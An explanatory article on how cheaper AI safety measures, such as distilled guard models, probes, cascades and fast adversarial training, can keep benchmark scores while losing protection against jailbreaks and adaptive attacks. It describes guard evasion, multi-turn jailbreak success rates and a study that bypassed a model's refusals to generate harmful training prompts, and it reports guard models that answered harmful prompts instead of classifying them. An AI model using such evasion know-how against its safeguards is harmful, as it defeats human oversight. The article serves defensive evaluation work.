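# When cheaper AI safety measures keep their test scores but lose protection

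## What is made cheaper, and what can be lost

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use several safety measures. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. Before a release, they pay people to attack the system and look for gaps (red-teaming), and they run evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with scored results. Each measure takes money or time, and developers have found cheaper substitutes for each. Many of the substitutes work well. Some score as well on tests as the measures they replace but protect less, and because most people look only at the score, the loss can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

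### Where the money goes

A guard model costs money because it is a second model that runs on every exchange. It outputs a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer sets. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

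*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, estimates the cost of placing two such guards around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop it from giving out chemical-weapons information. One guard read the prompt, and the other read the answer as Sonnet produced it and could cut it off partway. Both were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, further trained on synthetic examples. Together they added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet. The team calculated this from list prices and the extra text the guards would have to process, using average lengths from 1,000 exchanges in live traffic. An average exchange held about 19,300 tokens (word fragments) of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of the added cost came from having a second model read the prompt.

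Red-teaming takes expert time. For an earlier prototype of these guards, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None found a universal jailbreak, but that prototype ran on the larger Sonnet model. In automated tests of the cheaper Haiku guards, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. That is a strong result, but it is a different kind of evidence from thousands of hours of people trying to get past the safeguards.

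Sharma and colleagues give a reason to expect that training a guard with less data and computing power will weaken its protection. At a fixed false alarm rate, their guards caught more attacks when the guard was larger, when it had more training data and when the team disguised the training examples in more ways. Larger guards' performance also dropped less when prompts contained disguises absent from training.

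Evaluations take time as well as money. Tests for biological misuse can need custom datasets, extra training of the model under test and outside experts, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarised a Financial Times report. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the later o3. OpenAI's head of safety systems answered that automation had let the company balance speed and thoroughness. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's newer safety requirements slow the release of models.

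### How developers save

The most direct saving comes from using a smaller guard model. A developer can build one by distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports students between 16 and roughly 2,000 times smaller than their teacher, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3. On adversarial text, the students matched the teacher to within sampling error, although several raised more false alarms on harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored only about 0.6 on that text, where 1 is perfect, so a student that matches it is also a mediocre guard.

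A probe saves more computation. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns those numbers into a harm score. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes at Anthropic alongside a middle option, in which the developer retrains only the last layer of the main model as a classifier and shares the other layers. On their test set, the retrained layer did slightly better than a separate guard about a quarter the size of the main model. The better probes did about as well as a guard 2% of its size.

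Developers can also put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. In such a cascade, the cheap classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost as C = C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the total much. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second costs as much as the main model, and 5% of harmless prompts go on, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1% of the main model's cost. The team cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance on its test set. Some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes. However, the team points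 out that a harmful prompt the first stage misses never reaches the second.

Cascades are already in commercial use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content about biology or self-harm for a slower reasoning model to review. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reasoning model takes too much time and computing power to run on all content.

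Lighter safety fine-tuning reduces the work of training the main model to behave safely. Developers can use fewer examples, adjust fewer of the model's parameters, or have other models write and grade the examples. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) takes the last approach with small language models. One model writes harmful prompts that disguise their intent, and Llama Guard 3 grades the answers for safety. The method keeps the prompts that drew an unsafe answer, so types of harm that the grader misses will tend to drop out of the training data. Developers can also remove the separate guard model and train its behaviour into the main model through soft prompts, which are learned numbers placed before the user's text. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) reports that this method works well on unfamiliar attacks, but says that a strong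 attacker with full access to the model's parameters could probably defeat it.

Finally, evaluations can use fewer prompts, fewer days, fewer experts or a cheaper substitute for the real test. In automated red-teaming, one model attacks, a second answers and a third grades. *N-GLARE* (2025) skips generating answers and estimates safety from the model's activations on a stored set of attacks, at a hundredth of the cost or less. It judges the method by whether it ranks models in the same order as the full procedure, which helps a developer choose between two models but doesn't show how often the chosen one fails.

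### When a saving counts as a failure

A cheaper safety measure fails, in the sense that matters here, when three things are true of it:

1. It replaces an original version that somebody built and tested first.
2. It matches the original on the headline metric, the single reported figure that stands in for protection.
3. It falls short of the original on the safety property, which is the protection the measure is meant to give over all the inputs and attackers it is meant to cover.

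Some gap between the headline metric and the safety property is unavoidable. Developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on proxies, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Proxies can still be informative, and OpenAI found that models with better scores on one such test also tended to behave better in real use. But a badly chosen proxy can mislead, as in an example from Anthropic that Ryan relays in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question touching on suicide would score very well on refusal rate but would leave a person in crisis without help.

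A compressed language model can pass a quality check even though its behaviour has got worse. Engineers often accept a compressed model if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays close to the original's. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) set the limit at 15% above the original and gave models written procedures to carry out. One compressed version of Mistral-7B passed at 7% above, but invented about 1.7 more steps per query than the uncompressed model. With a Llama model, the same kind of compression happened to ruin the perplexity too, so the bad version failed the check.

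*UniComp* (2026) compared 17 combinations of model and compression method and found a rank correlation of −0.04 between how much general performance a model kept and how much safety it kept. For truthfulness, robustness and ethics, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. In this small sample, good performance after compression did not help predict whether a model had kept its safety. The near-zero correlation does not mean that safety collapsed, and the compressed versions of one Llama model kept most of their safety.

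A trade-off that the developer states openly looks similar but falls outside the definition. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's red-teamed prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and called it impractical. The blogger thezvi estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, which lean towards avoiding misses, fire on something like 5% of a normal user's queries. In both cases the loss was in convenience, but a developer could also announce that a cheaper guard misses twice as many attacks and use it anyway. People might object, but no metric would have hidden the loss from them.

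The other is a weakness that the original already had. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain-wave recordings, shows the pattern outside AI safety. Four compressed versions of one classifier stayed within a percentage point of the original's normal accuracy, but their accuracy fell to between 22% and 24% under direct attack. The uncompressed classifier did about as badly under the same attack, so the drop isn't evidence of damage from compression. The distilled copies of Llama Guard 3 also show an inherited weakness, at least in their low scores on adversarial text. Telling an inherited weakness from a new one requires running the original through the same hard test, which takes extra work and is easy to skip.

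### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests two guards on 1,000 harmful prompts. Of these, 900 resemble the prompts in the guards' training data and 100 are of an unfamiliar kind.

| | Original guard | Cheaper guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts caught (of 900) | 855 (95%) | 890 (98.9%) |
| Unfamiliar prompts caught (of 100) | 95 (95%) | 60 (60%) |
| All prompts caught (of 1,000) | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
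| Miss rate on unfamiliar prompts | 5% | 40% |

Both guards score 95%. If the harmful prompts in real use arrive in the same nine-to-one mixture, both will also let through the same number of them. This is average-case protection, and by that measure the swap loses nothing. But an attacker can choose to send only unfamiliar prompts, and the cheaper guard misses 40% of those, while the original missed 5%. Worst-case protection is the protection that remains against the most damaging choice of input. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who makes five attempts gets at least one prompt past the original guard about 23% of the time, and past the cheaper guard about 92% of the time.

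The headline figure also depends on what share of the test's harmful prompts were chosen to be unfamiliar. If that share is u, the original guard catches 95% of harmful prompts whatever u is, while the cheaper guard catches 0.989 × (1 − u) + 0.60 × u. The two rates are equal only at u = 0.1, the share in the test. The cheaper guard catches more than the original when u is lower, but only 87% at u = 0.3. A difference between the inputs in a test and those in use is called distribution shift. It can reduce protection even without an attacker, because users change what they ask about or begin writing in another language.

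Real guards show drops of this size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public benchmark prompts and on 145 new prompts, most of which hid a harmful request in a professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. This comparison is rougher than the one in the table above. The public set contained hundreds of harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so the two accuracies measure somewhat different things, and Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to be hard. Still, it is difficult to explain a 57-point drop by these differences alone.

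A cascade in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) comes closer to the example because it lets us compare a faster and a slower setting of the same guard. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Widening the margin within which the first stage passes a prompt to the second raised F1 from 0.911 to 0.912 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and added about 3.5 milliseconds of delay per prompt. A developer who looked only at the familiar data would see little reason to use the wider margin.

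Thresholds complicate any such comparison. The developer in the worked example could lower the cheaper guard's threshold until it caught 95 of the 100 unfamiliar prompts. It would then flag more harmless prompts too, but the table includes no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the increase would be small or large. This is why Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Without that step, a guard can look better just because it flags more prompts. In Young's tests, the small Llama Guard 3 beat the larger version on overall accuracy, 59.9% to 48.4%, and held up better on the new prompts. But it let through only 64% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the larger one, so some of its advantage may come from where its threshold was set.

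The table also assumes that the attacker already knows which prompts are unfamiliar to the guard. In practice, attackers find out by trying. They revise each attempt in response to the particular defence, and so move towards whatever the guard handles worst. A static test cannot reproduce this kind of adaptive attack because its prompts are fixed. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their probes and cascades had not faced adaptive attacks. The red-teamers whose prompts they reused had been attacking other classifiers, and a probe might do worse under direct attack, partly because it sits inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic later let people attack cheaper classifiers of this type.

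The gap between static and adaptive test results varies widely between systems. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, first with single prompts and then with attackers who rephrased and escalated over several turns. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather poorly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate of the group, about 8%. Turning off the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saves computation, but multi-turn attacks then succeeded 88% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the mode on. Cisco found this difference between modes in none of the public benchmarks or model cards it reviewed.

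## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers: faster robustness training that fails

The clearest early case of a faster safety measure that kept its test score but lost its protection comes from research on image classifiers, mostly from 2015 to 2022. Researchers could show the loss clearly because they had defined exactly what the attacker may do and could test a model with a stronger attack than the one it had trained on.

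### The cost of training against an attack

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, write the aim as:

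min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the classifier, θ is its parameters, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct label. The loss, ℓ, grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image, to make the loss as large as possible, but can't change any pixel value by more than ε. The developer chooses θ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. In most of the experiments below, ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and the images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

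Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in that direction.
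4. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each repetition requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network. With seven repetitions, plus one pass to update the parameters, each batch of images needs eight gradient computations, while ordinary training needs one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead, δ = ε × sign(gradient), so each batch needs only two. Wong and colleagues found that one pass through the training data (an epoch) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, close to the expected fourfold difference.

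### A large saving and a sudden collapse

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training because multi-step attacks easily broke the resulting models. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if the FGSM attack used in training began from a random point. They tested each CIFAR-10 model with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy against PGD | Training time (minutes) |
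|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The two failed models have the highest accuracy on normal images, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose one of them.

The successful version is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Wong and colleagues call it as effective as PGD training, but they compare it with a 2017 result of 45.8% accuracy against PGD attacks. PGD training reached 50.7% when it used the same general shortcuts for faster training. Those shortcuts also account for most of the speed-up. The fast method reached 45% accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the 2017 method, but PGD training with the shortcuts took 17 minutes.

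In other tests, the protection survived. For small networks that read handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of test images that no change within a limit of 0.1 could make the network misread. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Longer training could still ruin the method on the same kind of images. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained digit classifiers for 50 epochs. Against a 40-step attack with a limit of 0.3, the random-start version of FGSM training kept only 11% accuracy, while PGD training kept 93%.

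Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one instance. Around epoch 23, the model lost its protection, with accuracy against PGD falling from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training and the headline metric here, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

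### How the model defeats the cheap attack

FGSM computes the gradient once, at its starting point, and then takes a full step. This finds the worst case only if the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted range, which is roughly true early in training. But the training rewards the model only for low loss at the point where FGSM lands. The model can achieve that by becoming robust across the whole range, or by curving the loss so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless change. In the second case, damaging changes still exist elsewhere in the range, and PGD can find them because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Researchers call this gradient masking. Once it sets in, the training attack barely raises the loss, so the developer is in effect training on ordinary images.

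Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured a model every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. Between two checkpoints, accuracy on normal images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then moved the model's parameters in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Accuracy against PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and so gave training almost no signal to reverse the collapse.

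Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the model to more varied attacks, including changes smaller than the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change found by PGD out to the limit, which removed the variety. The model still reached 50.6% against PGD, versus 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and FGSM's single gradient is more accurate over short distances. FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness did about as well as the random-start version (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). If they are right, a random start only delays the failure until ε is larger, and in their tests the random-start method fell to 0% when they raised ε to 10/255.

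### Checking with a stronger attack

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues proposed running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images, and each batch needs two gradient computations, so the check adds less than 1% to the training compute. It raised accuracy against PGD from 0% to 38.9% for the first model in the table.

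But stopping early leaves the model undertrained. With ε at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% from an early-stopped random-start model and 30.7% from PGD training. Checking once per epoch can also miss a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Li, Jana and colleagues measured accuracy every ten batches and found that even a successful run had collapsed and then recovered within a few batches. None of their 25 longer runs got past epoch 70 without a collapse. They therefore checked every 20 batches and switched briefly to PGD training whenever accuracy fell by more than ten points.

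The attack used to check robustness can be too weak. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while the model was failing against a ten-step attack. In another run, even the ten-step attack was too weak. Accuracy against it on held-out images was 59% until the end of training, but the finished model scored 26% on test images against a 50-step attack and under 8% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.

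### Repairs and their costs

Later researchers tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss (regularisation). Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalises the model when the gradient at an image differs from the gradient at a random point nearby. This requires differentiating the gradient itself, and Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, put the result at about five times the cost of ordinary training. Xie and colleagues instead generate one three-step PGD example per batch and penalise the model for responding differently to it than to the FGSM version. They compared the methods over 200 epochs:

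| Training method | Accuracy against PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 0.3% | 124 |
| GradAlign | 32.5% | 486 |
| Xie and colleagues' penalty | 47.2% | 212 |
| Seven-step PGD | 48.0% | 493 |

In this test, GradAlign saved almost no time and gave less protection, but developers of a competing method ran the test. GradAlign did better in a second comparison. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods trained under identical conditions. GradAlign scored 48.0% against AutoAttack and took about 80% as long to train as the best PGD version, which scored 50.5%.

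Some repairs add very little computation. Huang and colleagues use smaller attack steps on images with large gradients, which are most likely to set off a collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few of the training attacks begin to lower the loss instead of raising it before the collapse, which gives an early warning. Penalising these attacks adds almost no computation. Pan's repair resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy against PGD falls more than eight points below its best. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with it, although Pan notes that so few runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later on the same run, and the model ended at 8% accuracy against AutoAttack instead of 51%.

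By 2026, the best one-step methods kept nearly all of PGD's protection on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, three of them scored about 50% against AutoAttack and took roughly 40% as long to train as the best PGD version. One of the three, LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, also roughly matched PGD on two harder image collections. Another, NuAT, scored 14% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 27% for PGD. A developer who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have had no reason to choose LIET over NuAT.

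The choice of test attack can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Against a 50-step PGD attack, a one-step method called SSAT scored 51% and plain PGD training scored 46%. Against AutoAttack, SSAT scored 38% and plain PGD training scored 44%.

### Distillation as a defence

Gradient masking had already misled researchers about defensive distillation. In this method, a developer trains one network normally, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels. It was meant to protect the second network without the extra computation of generating attacks during training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients available to attackers by a factor of 10³⁰.

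In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) added that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner) broke it with a slightly modified standard attack that succeeded on 96.4% of images. Distillation had made the gradients too small for existing attacks to use, but images could still be altered to fool the network. A month later, the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

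Adversarially robust distillation uses a teacher that is already robust and trains the smaller student on attacked images. It can work well, but a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to images that the student is too small to learn robustly. They trained 60 models of each size and counted how many of the 50,000 training images all 60 got wrong. The count was 8,979 for a small network and 1,559 for a much larger one. When the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match that confidence only by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. Matching an uncertain teacher requires less of this memorisation.

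Across five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, while students of an uncertain teacher averaged 50.6%. Their accuracy on normal images was almost the same, at 84.3% and 85.1%. The two teachers may also have differed in other ways, but Lee and Chung found the same relationship between teacher confidence and student robustness across a wider collection of public models, where the teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with the student's. Their mathematical proof covers only a simplified two-layer network.

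### What carries over to language models

The mechanism should carry over to language models and guards, at least in outline. A model or guard trained against one fast attack can learn to resist only that attack, and a test with the same attack will then overstate its protection. Developers also have a strong reason to save compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) judged large-scale adversarial training unappealing for language models because both the training and the attacks take so much compute.

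These measurements do not carry over to language models. An image attacker in these experiments can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attackers on language models face no comparable limit, since they can write anything, and that people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Automated search is also weaker on text because gradients are less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, and Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still find worse failures than automated methods do. A developer who distils a guard model, or trains a model to imitate another's refusals, therefore has no equivalent of the 50-step PGD attack to test it with. A good result against automated attacks is weaker evidence of protection for a language model than for a CIFAR-10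 classifier.

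## Benchmark comparisons of small and large guard models

Developers who shrink a guard model usually compare it with larger guards on public benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Small guards do well in these comparisons, and some with under half a billion parameters match guards with seven or eight billion. But two guards with the same score can classify prompts differently, and both may do much worse on unpublished prompts.

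### How developers distil a guard

A distilled guard learns from its teacher's verdicts on many prompts and answers. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, an early example, trained the student to minimise a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ × BCE(label, student)

The KL term measures how far the student's probability of harm is from the teacher's. The BCE (binary cross-entropy) term grows when the student gives a low probability to the correct label. The team set λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.5. A developer can train the student on the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, or first round each one to yes or no. Soft targets carry more information because they distinguish clear cases from borderline ones, but rounded labels worked best in this case.

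The existing training data contained too few kinds of harmful request, and students trained on it alone generalised poorly. The team therefore bypassed a small language model's refusals and had it write 100,000 more harmful requests. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and the teacher, Llama Guard 3-8B, labelled the results. These synthetic examples have no labels except the teacher's, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes as correct answers.

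The table gives averages over four benchmarks. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks harmful text above harmless text across all thresholds.

| Guard | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with synthetic prompts | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Student without them | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
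| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 0.704 | 0.789 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.748 | not available |

Running the student on one benchmark cost 2.2 cents, compared with 8.3 cents for the teacher, and used 12% as much memory. The student had a higher average score, but its F1 was higher than the teacher's on two benchmarks and lower on the other two, including OpenAI's moderation set (0.724 to 0.806). One of the two benchmarks where it did better was WildGuardMix, which had also supplied its original training data.

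Lee and colleagues also tested prompts from four automated jailbreak methods, and both guards detected them well. However, those methods were designed to break chat models, so the prompts were not tailored to either guard. Both guards failed on encoded harmful text, with AUPRC below 0.5. After brief extra training that included 25 encoded examples, the smaller student guard passed 0.9, while the larger teacher still did badly.

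In another experiment, the team trained a model to write prompts whose answers a small guard would score as harmful, then had the teacher check them. Against two older small classifiers, the prompt writer earned 0.84 from the classifier and 0.00 from the teacher, so it had only learned to set off false alarms. Against the distilled student, it earned 0.83 from the student and 0.82 from the teacher. This is good evidence that the student's alarms are sound even under a determined search. An attacker, however, would search for harmful prompts that the guard lets through.

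A developer can also distil the guard into the model it protects. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (June 2026), a Qualcomm team trained 100 soft-prompt vectors to make a model refuse wherever Llama Guard 3-1B would have blocked its answer, and otherwise answer as before. Generating one token with a small Llama model took 2.15 billion operations without protection, 4.60 billion with the guard and 2.35 billion with the soft prompts. On a well-known role-play jailbreak, a larger Llama model gave safe answers 77% of the time with the soft prompts, up from 37% without them.

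Most of these tests used Llama Guard 3-8B, from the same family as the teacher, as the judge. On one benchmark, it rated 71% of the small model's unprotected answers safe, while an unrelated judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, rated 92% safe. The Granite Guardian score therefore had much less room to improve, but it still rose by six points.

The team also tried a second training formula, which reached a comparable safety score but made the model refuse 84.6% of 2,000 safe prompts, compared with 36.1% for the preferred formula and 35.9% for the original system with its guard. The safety score did not reflect this difference. The team's warning about strong attackers with full access to the parameters applies especially to those who target the soft prompts directly. The team also says that the distilled model inherits weaknesses from both the base model and the guard.

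### Equal scores from different decisions

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalisation, how well a student model labels new data, from fidelity, how closely it matches its teacher's predictions. A simple measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of items that both models label the same way.

Two guard models with the same accuracy can disagree on many prompts. Suppose a teacher and a student each give the correct yes-or-no label to 900 of 1,000 prompts. They agree on every prompt if they fail on the same 100, but disagree on 200 if their mistakes don't overlap. In that case, the student has corrected 100 of its teacher's mistakes and added 100 of its own. Accuracy is still 90%, but if the new mistakes all concern one subject, an attacker has a gap that did not exist before. In general, two guards with error rates e₁ and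 e₂ on yes-or-no labels can disagree on anything from |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂ of the items, provided the error rates add up to no more than 1.

Student models often fail to match their teachers even when they could. Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers to copy teachers of identical design, so a perfect copy was possible, and still found large differences. They give two main explanations. The training examples may not determine what the teacher would do on other inputs, or training may fail to make the student match the teacher even on the examples it uses. Students also matched their teachers poorly in a test on film reviews, but agreement exceeded 99% for a simple digit classifier with plenty of examples.

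Some student models scored higher than their teachers, so they cannot be perfect copies. The HarmAug student's F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, was 0.14 higher than its teacher's, so it must have classified many of those prompts differently.

Two guard models from the same family can make errors on quite different items. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama Guard 3-1B, which had an F1 of 0.670, with Llama Guard 3-8B, which had 0.705. It also reports an F1 of 0.810 for an ideal combination that uses the large guard only on the 5.09% of items where it is right and the small one is wrong. The combination could outscore the large guard by that much only if the small guard was right on a good many items that the large one got wrong.

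The small guard's mistakes were also hard to identify from its own confidence. The team trained a router to pick out the items that needed the large guard, and it averaged an F1 of 0.50. Selecting the items the small guard was unsure about averaged only 0.35. A cascade that relies on the first stage's uncertainty will miss the cases where that stage is confidently wrong.

### Public prompts and new ones

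Young tested guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy dropped the most on the new prompts and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly by their performance on unfamiliar prompts, and that this Granite model or Llama Guard 3-1B might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

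Some of the drops in score look larger than they were because the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A guard that lets almost everything through will score reasonably well on the public set, which has 500 harmless prompts according to the study's totals, and badly on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals allow a comparison on harmful prompts alone, but only as ranges, because the study does not give each guard's score on the ten harmless new prompts.

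| Guard | Accuracy, public to new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% to 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
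| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% to 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% to 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard still falls by between 53 and 62 points under this check. Llama Guard 3-8B's 26-point fall disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also lost little or nothing, but it had caught only half of the public harmful prompts. Its 6.5-point fall in accuracy is smaller than the margin of error on 145 prompts, which Young puts at 8.2 points either way.

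That Granite model has other problems that count against recommending it. It let through only 65.7% of harmless prompts. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the harmful material it should have blocked. Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of cases.

The three guards that did best on the public prompts each lost at least 30 points on the new ones. They may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination) or learned their blunt style, or the new prompts may be harder, as Young expected. Young acknowledges that the data cannot separate these explanations. Some of the labels are also disputable. In the categories that a guard should refuse, Young's examples include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard that allows these prompts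 may be working as its developer intended.

In a starker case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector with 184 million parameters had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. Memorisation would explain this, but so would a difference in task. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, which is half harmful and half harmless. The harmful half is largely direct requests, and a detector built to spot attempts to override a model's instructions might reasonably ignore such requests. Young counts the same prompts as public, so whether a prompt is new depends on when the developer trained the guard.

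### When the smaller guard wins

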